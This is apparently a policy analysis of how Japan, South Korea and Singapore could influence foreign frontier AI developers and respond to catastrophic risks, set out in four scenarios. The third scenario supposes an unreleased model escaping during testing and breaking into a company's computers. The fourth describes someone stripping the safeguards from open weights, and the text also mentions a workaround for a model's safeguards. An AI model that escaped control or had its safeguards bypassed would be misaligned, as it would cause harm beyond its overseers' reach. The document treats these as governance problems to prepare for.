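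AI developers would struggle badly without Korean memory chips. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements for Samsung and SK hynix to supply its Stargate data centres. But an embargo would also badly hurt South Korea, since semiconductors made up about a quarter of its exports that year. It would harm careful developers as well as careless ones, because many of them depend on the same chipmakers. Existing models would keep running on chips that are already installed.

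Japan has seen such pressure weaken. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on three materials that Korean chipmakers needed, including hydrogen fluoride and light-sensitive chemicals. Japan denied that it was retaliating. Korean companies developed other sources, and Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride lost sales. Japan eased the controls in 2023, after a new Korean government proposed a settlement of the dispute.

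Japan has also allied itself with the United States on AI supply chains. In mid-November 2026 the two countries, Britain and seven others signed a declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind them. The signatories had China in mind, according to Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026). Japan could hardly threaten to interrupt deliveries to American companies after promising to help secure the supply chain.

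A private deal is more plausible than an embargo. A government could help a developer secure memory chips or electricity and ask in return for early warning of any flaws the developer's models find in the national grid.

Singapore can set conditions for hosting data centres because it has little land or power to spare and companies compete for permission to build. It paused approvals of new data centres in 2019, and when it chose four operators in 2023, it considered their energy efficiency, among other things. It could add safety conditions, such as requiring operators to check the identity of anyone who rents large amounts of computing power and to cut off customers who attack others. But much of the demand that Singapore could not meet went to neighbouring Johor, in Malaysia. A host government also has no control over models running in other countries.

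### Convening and the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's other advantage is that Americans and Chinese both come when it invites them. On 26 April 2025, while a large machine-learning conference was in town, it brought together more than 100 participants. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Chinese universities. The result was the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which sets out research problems in three areas:

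- **Risk assessment:** measuring what a system can do and how much harm it could cause, for example whether it could find flaws in a substation's software.
- **Development:** specifying how a system should behave and building it so that it does.
- **Control:** monitoring a system after release, intervening when it misbehaves, and making society more resilient to failures.

The document argues that competing companies and countries share an interest in some of this research, including ways to verify what a system does. Researchers can publish a better test without revealing how to build a better model.

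Such different organisations could agree on research priorities partly because doing so required very little of developers. Nobody promised to test a particular model or delay its release. The consensus could still strengthen later demands, because a developer will find it harder to dismiss a bad result from a test that its own researchers helped to design. Singapore's proposed international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming could also strengthen them, because a developer may follow a standard that large customers adopt even where no law requires it to.

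### The American order of 12 June

Reliance on foreign models also gives other governments leverage over Asia. The clearest example is the June 2026 export control that South Korea's AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, cited in his August warning. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

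Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen this workaround reveal only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to Just Security, the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has often done this for chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

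On 26 June the US government let some American companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). According to GovConWire, these companies run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A Korean grid operator that relied on either model to look for flaws would have been without it for more than two weeks, while some American operators regained access to Mythos four days earlier.

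No Asian government has comparable power over an American developer. Anthropic considered the order a mistake but obeyed the same night and accepted the disruption to its customers worldwide. If Japan's AI Safety Institute found that an American model could shut down substations, the fastest way to get the model withdrawn might be to convince officials in Washington. Japan would depend on the judgement of officials weighing American interests. They may also act without warning an ally, as they seem to have done in June.

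### Sovereign models: leverage or another racer?

South Korea is responding by building its own models. Its national foundation model project gives competing teams computing power and other support, and originally aimed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated two of the five teams, including Naver Cloud, which had used a component from a Chinese model. Nam reports that by August the project faced doubts about how the government evaluates the models, who will use them and whether they can compete. Ha wanted to review whether the project was still viable and how Korea could "join the leading group".

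In Japan's second Basic Plan, "AI sovereignty" covers more than building models. The Cabinet Office wants Japan to be able to choose and run trustworthy AI without depending too much on any one country or company. It also wants Japan to become more indispensable in chips, equipment and materials, and to gain negotiating power as a result. This plan closely follows Hirschman's logic, since it would reduce Japan's dependence on others while increasing their dependence on Japan.

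A domestic model increases leverage mainly by making a threat to block a foreign one more believable. If Korean banks and ministries can switch to a Korean model for office work, even one behind the frontier, blocking an American model would do the country less harm, so the developer has to treat a block as more likely. But a weaker model is a poor substitute for finding flaws in a power grid, because defenders need at least as much skill as the attackers. Korea would still be vulnerable to another American export control in this kind of work, where losing access could do the most damage.

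A Korean frontier model would solve that problem by adding another developer to the race. This could push American and Chinese companies to move faster and give criminals another set of weights to steal. The danger is small so far, because models such as SK Telecom's A.X K1 are far below the compute threshold for Korea's safety duties. The danger would grow if the project succeeded, especially because several of its teams have published their models' weights.

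By contrast, Korean officials could inspect a Korean developer's offices and order it to make changes. They have even more influence over teams that need public support. The ministry could require these teams, as a condition of support, to give South Korea's AI Safety Institute a version of each model without safeguards before releasing the model. This would give the institute far better access than its memorandum with OpenAI promises. The ministry could also forbid the teams to publish the weights of a model that failed a test for dangerous abilities.

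Adrien Abecassis and colleagues argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that countries outside the race between the United States and China should pool their computing power, data and talent. Building a model together would spread the cost and might reduce the number of separate projects, but the partners would have to agree on who could use the model and who could switch it off.

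### Acting together

In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together, because countries that negotiate alone with a much stronger one negotiate from weakness. On AI, he wanted to avoid having to choose between hegemons and the giant cloud companies. The inequality shows how cooperation could change a developer's decision. Suppose ten countries, each with a $500 million market, demand the three-month delay listed in the table. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that they will shut it out, its expected loss is $500 million and it refuses. If it sees that they are united and raises its estimate to 40%, its expected loss is $2 billion and it complies.

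The countries would find it difficult to stay united, because each would like the others to make the threat while its own companies kept access to the model, and the developer could offer the most hesitant government a better deal. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) goes much further, proposing that a coalition use trade measures to discourage others from building superintelligence. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to start such a confrontation.

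Common reporting forms are much easier to agree on because they lower developers' costs. Japan, Singapore and South Korea could accept the documents that developers already write for the EU and California, which would cost little more than translation. The governments would learn only what those documents contain, but they could add a short annex on, for example, attacks in Korean and Japanese or equipment that their power grids use.

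Under mutual recognition of evaluations, each country would accept a test that another had carried out properly. Sixteen countries with fines like the one assumed for Japan could then make the $5 million grid test worth paying for, since their expected fines would total $5.2 million. But a developer could choose the most lenient evaluator, and every country would then accept that evaluator's mistakes. To prevent this, the countries would have to agree on how much access an evaluator needs and share full reports so that others could check them.

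The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, takes up some of these ideas. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a standard format for publishing non-sensitive results. They also see value in sharing information about serious incidents and the warning signs that precede them. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. But they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the declaration contains no sanctions.

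Japan probably joined the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) shortly after the first list of signatories came out. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists six governments, not including Japan, but notes that the list was still open. The Dutch government's version, dated 10 November, names nine, including Japan and the United Kingdom. The report on 11 November that Japan had refused to sign (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*) therefore appears to be wrong, or at least out of date. The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither page explains why. South Korea and Singapore are on neither list.

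Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the declaration, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained the declaration lacks enforcement power. It also sets no shared limits on risk, so two governments could read the same test result and disagree about whether the developer should hold the model back.

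Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Paris meeting that Japan hopes to host an AI summit soon, Jiji Press reports in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). As host, Japan could propose that all participating countries use the same incident form and send it by a set deadline. It could also ask each developer to name someone whom a foreign grid operator can call at night. Singapore and South Korea could accept these measures without signing the Paris text, and the measures would require so little of developers that refusing would be embarrassing.

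## Four catastrophic-risk cases put to the three regimes

A grid operator who can call a developer at night still needs a government that can act on the answer. Handling a catastrophe takes five functions:

1. learn of the danger
2. measure what the model can do
3. decide how to respond, with the legal authority to enforce the decision
4. stop the model or restrict its use
5. limit the damage

The first four functions form a chain, because nobody can order a developer to fix a danger that nobody has noticed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each function works in time in 70% of emergencies and that they fail independently. All four then work in 24% of emergencies (0.7^4). If the government can limit the damage well enough in half of the rest, 38% of all emergencies still end in catastrophe. Improving one of the four functions from 70% to 90% lowers this to about 35%, while improving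 damage limitation from 50% to 70% lowers it to about 23%. A government that cannot stop a foreign model may therefore still be able to do a lot by limiting the damage.

### Case 1: a model on sale helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a foreign company sells a general-purpose model worldwide, and the model gives real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. This is the easiest case for the three countries' AI laws, because officials know who provides the model and people in all three countries can buy it.

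Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act lets Japan ask the developer about the danger, but the developer may refuse to answer. J-AISI plans to test models for this kind of help by fiscal 2028. In the second Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office puts the National Police Agency in charge of responding to terrorism that uses AI, including biological terrorism. The police can arrest the would-be attacker, but they cannot make the developer restrict the model. The planned amendment would let the government order safety measures, since it would cover biological terrorism and a popular model would have enough Japanese users.

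In South Korea, a developer covered by Article 32 of the AI Basic Act should already have assessed the risk and reported the results. The science minister could demand documents and order the developer to correct a breach. Article 32 would not apply to a model below the compute threshold, but the intelligence service could still study it. 방 (2026) reports in *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축* that the service set up an AI security centre in February 2025 and plans to extend its safety evaluations from language models to agents.

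Singapore could only ask the developer to act. An order from Japan or South Korea might not be enough either, because the person making the weapon could be using the model in another country.

All three countries have older laws that restrict who may hold dangerous pathogens and ban biological weapons. Japan's infectious disease law regulates pathogens in four classes, South Korea requires official permission to hold the most dangerous ones, and Singapore has a Biological Agents and Toxins Act. These laws apply whichever AI model someone used, but they don't let officials restrict the model's advice. After an attack, health authorities can isolate patients and trace their contacts. This may still be too late, because a disease can spread widely before doctors recognise it, as COVID-19 showed.

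### Case 2: criminals use AI-found flaws against infrastructure

Governments began to prepare in earnest for attacks like the one on the power grid in April 2026, after Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos model. Digital Today reported on 14 April that South Korea's science ministry had held emergency meetings and the presidential National Security Office had ordered ministries to respond. A day later, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) warned that frontier models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and write an attack from months to hours. The CSA had not yet seen signs of such misuse, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026).

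Japan adopted a package called Project YATA-Shield on 18 May. It covers infrastructure operators in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine, Jiji Press reports in *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*. A summary in Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* lists nine measures. Five are about finding and repairing flaws:

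- closer work with foreign governments and large technology companies
- alerts to software vendors
- technical support from J-AISI
- development of new technology
- use of powerful AI in cyber defence

The other four are alerts to infrastructure operators, early work in finance for other sectors to copy, training, and protection of the government's own systems.

The alerts called on executives to treat security as a necessary investment, repair flaws quickly and prepare for recovery. They called on vendors to remove flaws before releasing software and to get patches to customers early. This advice was sensible but, as soft law, not binding. Starting with finance also meant that power companies might have to wait to learn from the banks' experience.

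Japan has some hard law on cyberattacks too. Parliament passed two cyber defence acts in May 2025, and the government created the National Cybersecurity Office that July, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The acts require operators of essential infrastructure to report attacks, and allow the police and the Self-Defense Forces to break into and disable servers that attackers use. On 31 July 2026 the government adopted uniform security standards for critical infrastructure and a policy on hunting for hidden intruders, Anderson Mori & Tomotsune report.

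The attacks continued, reaching more than 100 on major Japanese sectors by late October, according to *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (Martins, 2026). On 6 November the government announced a 10 billion yen emergency package, including a rescue team for companies under attack and a group of experts who will use AI to find weaknesses. It also plans to strengthen its ability to get into hackers' servers, a practice that became legal in October, according to *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (ABC News, 2026). Three weeks after the announcement, dozens of officials began approaching companies that had been attacked or seemed likely to be next, *Japan Govt Launches Unit to Advise Firms on Cyber Threats* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports.

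The wave of breaches does not prove that YATA-Shield failed, because attackers may also have become more capable. The government does not appear to have published how many operators acted on its alerts. Busy managers can leave alerts unread, so sending officials to likely victims is a good response.

Japan may also have gained a way to test Mythos. *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense*, on the news aggregator PulseAugur, reports that the government obtained access through contacts with Washington and Anthropic. This is thin evidence, and access for defence may not include a version without safeguards.

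South Korea's plan, announced on 29 May, includes sharing information about flaws quickly and managing patches centrally, according to the OECD's *South Korea Launches Joint Public-Private Response to AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), Samsung and SK hynix then joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive use of Mythos. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Enters the 'Semiconductor Security War'... Samsung, SK hynix Deploy Mythos* says the chipmakers were already using the model. But SBS Star's *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* reports that Korean participants had not put it to practical use when American export controls cut them off about ten days later. Park's *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (2026) reports that the fear of losing access again has sped up work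 on a Korean security model.

Korea divides responsibility for cybersecurity among several agencies. The intelligence service oversees critical public infrastructure, the science ministry much of the private sector, and the Financial Services Commission the banks. Simultaneous attacks on the grid, a phone network and a bank could therefore involve all three. *Korea mulls creation of cross-gov't cybersecurity command* (Bahk, 2026) reports that on 3 November President Lee Jae Myung ordered a review of whether to create a single body. The intelligence service had asked more than 2,100 public bodies to check their systems. The science ministry was inspecting about 170 major private facilities and was due to finish by the end of the year. Hwang Suk-jin, a security professor at Dongguk University, warned that self-assessment can become a formality and called for regular simulated attacks and on-site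 inspections.

A new Korean team on cyber resilience has until the first quarter of 2027 to write a strategy, according to 김, so the strategy may come after a January attack. Money is also short. The science ministry plans to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure next year but less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026).

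A minister told parliament that Singapore could not test Mythos itself because it had no direct access to the model in May (MDDI, the digital development ministry, 2026). The government relied instead on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with the major developers. The security minister, K Shanmugam, said several of those developers had engineers in Singapore (Singapore Law Watch, *Operators of critical services in S'pore must urgently raise defences*).

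Singapore has stronger powers over the owners of critical computer systems. Under the Cybersecurity Act, CSA can give them enforceable directions. In a serious and imminent emergency, section 23 lets a minister order any person or organisation to take measures against a threat to computers. On 5 May CSA wrote to the boards of all owners of critical systems with its expectations. In July the government made every board member accountable for cybersecurity and said a binding code on cloud services would follow later in the year, according to *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* (Lee, 2026).

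CSA could use its powers to get a flaw in the grid repaired before January without help from the model's developer. However, engineers have to install a patch in stages and be ready to undo it, while attackers can sometimes find the next flaw in minutes. Singapore tested its defenders against hundreds of AI agents in November. The agents could take control of a simulated network within hours, according to *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time* (Kong, 2026).

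### Case 3: an unreleased model gets out

Suppose a Californian developer has only used a new model internally, and during a test the model breaks out and gets into the computers of a shipping company in Osaka. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July was a mild version of this case.

This model is not a service and has no Japanese users, so the duties in Japan's outline do not appear to apply to it, although unexpected behaviour is one of the risks the government wants to cover. The developer may sell other models to millions of people in Japan, but those duties depend on how much each service is used, not on the company as a whole. Article 16 is broader. It covers harm from developing AI as well as from using it, so officials could at least ask the developer what happened.

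South Korea's Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and a break-in at a company in Busan might count as such an effect. But the duties fall on companies that provide AI to others or use it to serve customers, and the developer could argue that it had not provided this model to anyone. The science ministry could reply that the developer is already regulated because it sells other models in Korea, so Article 32 covers every model it trains above the threshold. Both readings are plausible, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

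Singapore would have to rely on its general laws. The Computer Misuse Act covers attacks from abroad on computers in Singapore, but prosecutors would have to prove that someone acted knowingly, and a developer that did not expect its model's actions probably did not act knowingly.

Voluntary warnings might come sooner. In October Shanmugam announced that Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier developers for more transparency and cooperation, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the companies showed "an attitude of cooperation". That is encouraging, but it doesn't commit them to a deadline.

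KISA is also drafting security guidelines for AI agents after a surge in incidents involving rogue agents, according to The News International's *South Korea to develop strict security guidelines for autonomous AI agents* (2026). The guidelines are meant for deployment in critical industries, so they would not control tests in a Californian laboratory.

Japan's power to disable attacking servers may be more useful here than its AI law, because that power depends on where an attack comes from, not on who uses the AI. Officials would still have to trace the attack, and they might hesitate to disable an American company's server.

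Legislators could close much of the legal gap by making the duty to report apply to any company that sells AI in the country and cover that company's unreleased models. The developer would then have to warn Japan about the breakout even if the model had no Japanese users.

### Case 4: an open-weight model loses its safeguards

Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of a capable model, and someone downloads it, removes its safeguards and shares the altered copy. In May MDDI expected open models to reach cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos within months. Several people and companies could be the provider:

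- The laboratory built the model and made it available, so it is probably a developer under Korean law, even if it charged nothing. Japan's outline covers those who provide information-processing services using AI, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and publishing a file may not count as a service.
- The platform that hosts the file offers storage and downloads. Neither the Korean Act nor the Japanese outline clearly makes it the provider.
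- The person who removed the safeguards might count as the developer of a new model in Korea, but officials may never learn who it was.
- A company that runs the altered model for paying customers is the clearest provider in both countries, and the easiest to order to stop.
- A criminal who runs the model on a private computer is only a user and has no duties under either text.

The original laboratory may also fall outside Korea's safety duties because of the compute threshold, and outside Japan's because few people in Japan use its own service.

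Measuring the danger is much easier than in the other cases, because the AI safety institutes can test open weights without anyone's permission if they have the staff and computers. Their results could give grid operators a few days' or weeks' warning. But no government could recall the copies. Officials could ask the platform to remove the file, and in an emergency Singapore's minister could order a local data centre to stop running the model, but criminals could still use a copy elsewhere.

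### What each government can do now

The table shows the powers in force on 5 December 2026, with proposals in the last column. "Order" means that a body can legally require information, "ask" means that it depends on the developer's cooperation, and "alone" means that the government needs no cooperation. "If covered" means that the power exists only if the AI Basic Act applies to the model. Deciding and stopping share a column because the power to decide is of little use without the power to stop.

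| Case | Country | Learn | Measure | Decide and stop | Limit the damage | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biological weapon | Japan | Ask | Ask | Nobody | Police and health ministry | Duty to report; orders to the provider |
| 1. Biological weapon | South Korea | Order, if covered | Ask | Science minister, if covered | Police and disease control agency | Power to designate dangerous models |
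| 1. Biological weapon | Singapore | Ask | Ask | Nobody | Police and health authorities | None known |
| 2. Infrastructure | Japan | Order, from victims | Ask | Nobody, except for attacking servers | Cybersecurity office and ministries | Duty to report; orders to the provider |
| 2. Infrastructure | South Korea | Order, from victims | Ask | Science minister, if covered | Intelligence service, science ministry, financial regulator | Power to designate models; single cyber body |
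| 2. Infrastructure | Singapore | Order, from victims | Ask | Minister, within Singapore | CSA | Binding cloud code, due in 2026 |
| 3. Unreleased model | Japan | Ask | Ask | Nobody, except for attacking servers | Cybersecurity office and ministries | None that clearly applies |
| 3. Unreleased model | South Korea | Unclear | Ask | Unclear | Intelligence service, science ministry, financial regulator | Power to designate models, if it covers unreleased ones |
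| 3. Unreleased model | Singapore | Ask | Ask | Minister, within Singapore | CSA | None known |
| 4. Open weights | Japan | Alone | Alone | Nobody, except for attacking servers | Depends on the misuse | Orders to companies that sell the model as a service |
| 4. Open weights | South Korea | Alone | Alone | Science minister, for companies and models covered | Depends on the misuse | Power to designate dangerous models |
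| 4. Open weights | Singapore | Alone | Alone | Minister, within Singapore | Depends on the misuse | None known |

The Singaporean minister's emergency power applies only to threats to computers, so it would not help against a biological weapon.

### The argument that these regimes have usable capacity

Defenders of deployment-based regimes can build their case on five premises.

1. Officials already have reporting channels. The evidence is good for infrastructure, because operators must report serious attacks. Whether foreign developers would use such channels is a matter of judgement, and some companies have already declined to help with Japan's inquiries.
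2. The countries have trained testers. Singapore's application tests and the institutes' joint exercises are evidence of real skill. It takes judgement to conclude that the same people could soon test whether a model can attack a power grid.
3. Sector regulators can make operators repair their systems. The statutes show that they have the powers, and the Korean inspections show that officials act on them. Nobody seems to have published how many dangerous flaws they have closed, so the benefit is still a judgement.
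4. Governments have emergency powers. This is true as a matter of law, but no official appears to have used one against a frontier developer, so their effect is a guess.
5. Legislators can amend the law quickly. South Korea finished its enforcement decree in ten weeks, and the Japanese working group outlined a bill in a month. But eight months after Mythos appeared, Japan's parliament still has no bill. Whether that is fast enough depends on how soon a catastrophe could happen, which nobody knows.

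### The argument that they act too late, on the wrong party and without access

The opposing case has four premises.

1. Deployment-based regimes act after the harm. Japan's November package followed dozens of breaches, which supports this premise. The April and May warnings are evidence against it, because Singapore issued its first one before it saw any misuse.
2. They put duties on the wrong party. The texts show that most duties fall on deployers and infrastructure operators, while only the developer can build safeguards into a model it keeps to itself. But the operator is the right party to repair a substation. Whether duties on developers would prevent more harm is a judgement, since nobody has compared the two.
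3. They lack access to what matters. The evidence here is strong. Singapore admitted that it could not test Mythos, and South Korea lost access within days. How much this matters is a judgement, because a government can still act on a British test result.
4. A government without early access and power over developers cannot prevent a catastrophe. This is a judgement, and it is too sweeping. An engineer who repairs the flaw in the grid's software has protected the grid from every model that could have exploited it, including an open one.

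The fourth premise is more convincing for biological weapons, because nobody can patch a population like software. It is also convincing for an escaped model whose developer tells nobody. The defenders' premises are strongest for cyberattacks, where the three governments have done most of their work.

Exercises could replace some of these judgements with evidence. Singapore could include a foreign developer in its next exercise and have it report, at two in the morning, that an unreleased model has escaped. Organisers could time how long the warning takes to reach CSA, how long someone takes to decide what to do, and how long the grid's engineers take to disconnect the equipment at risk.
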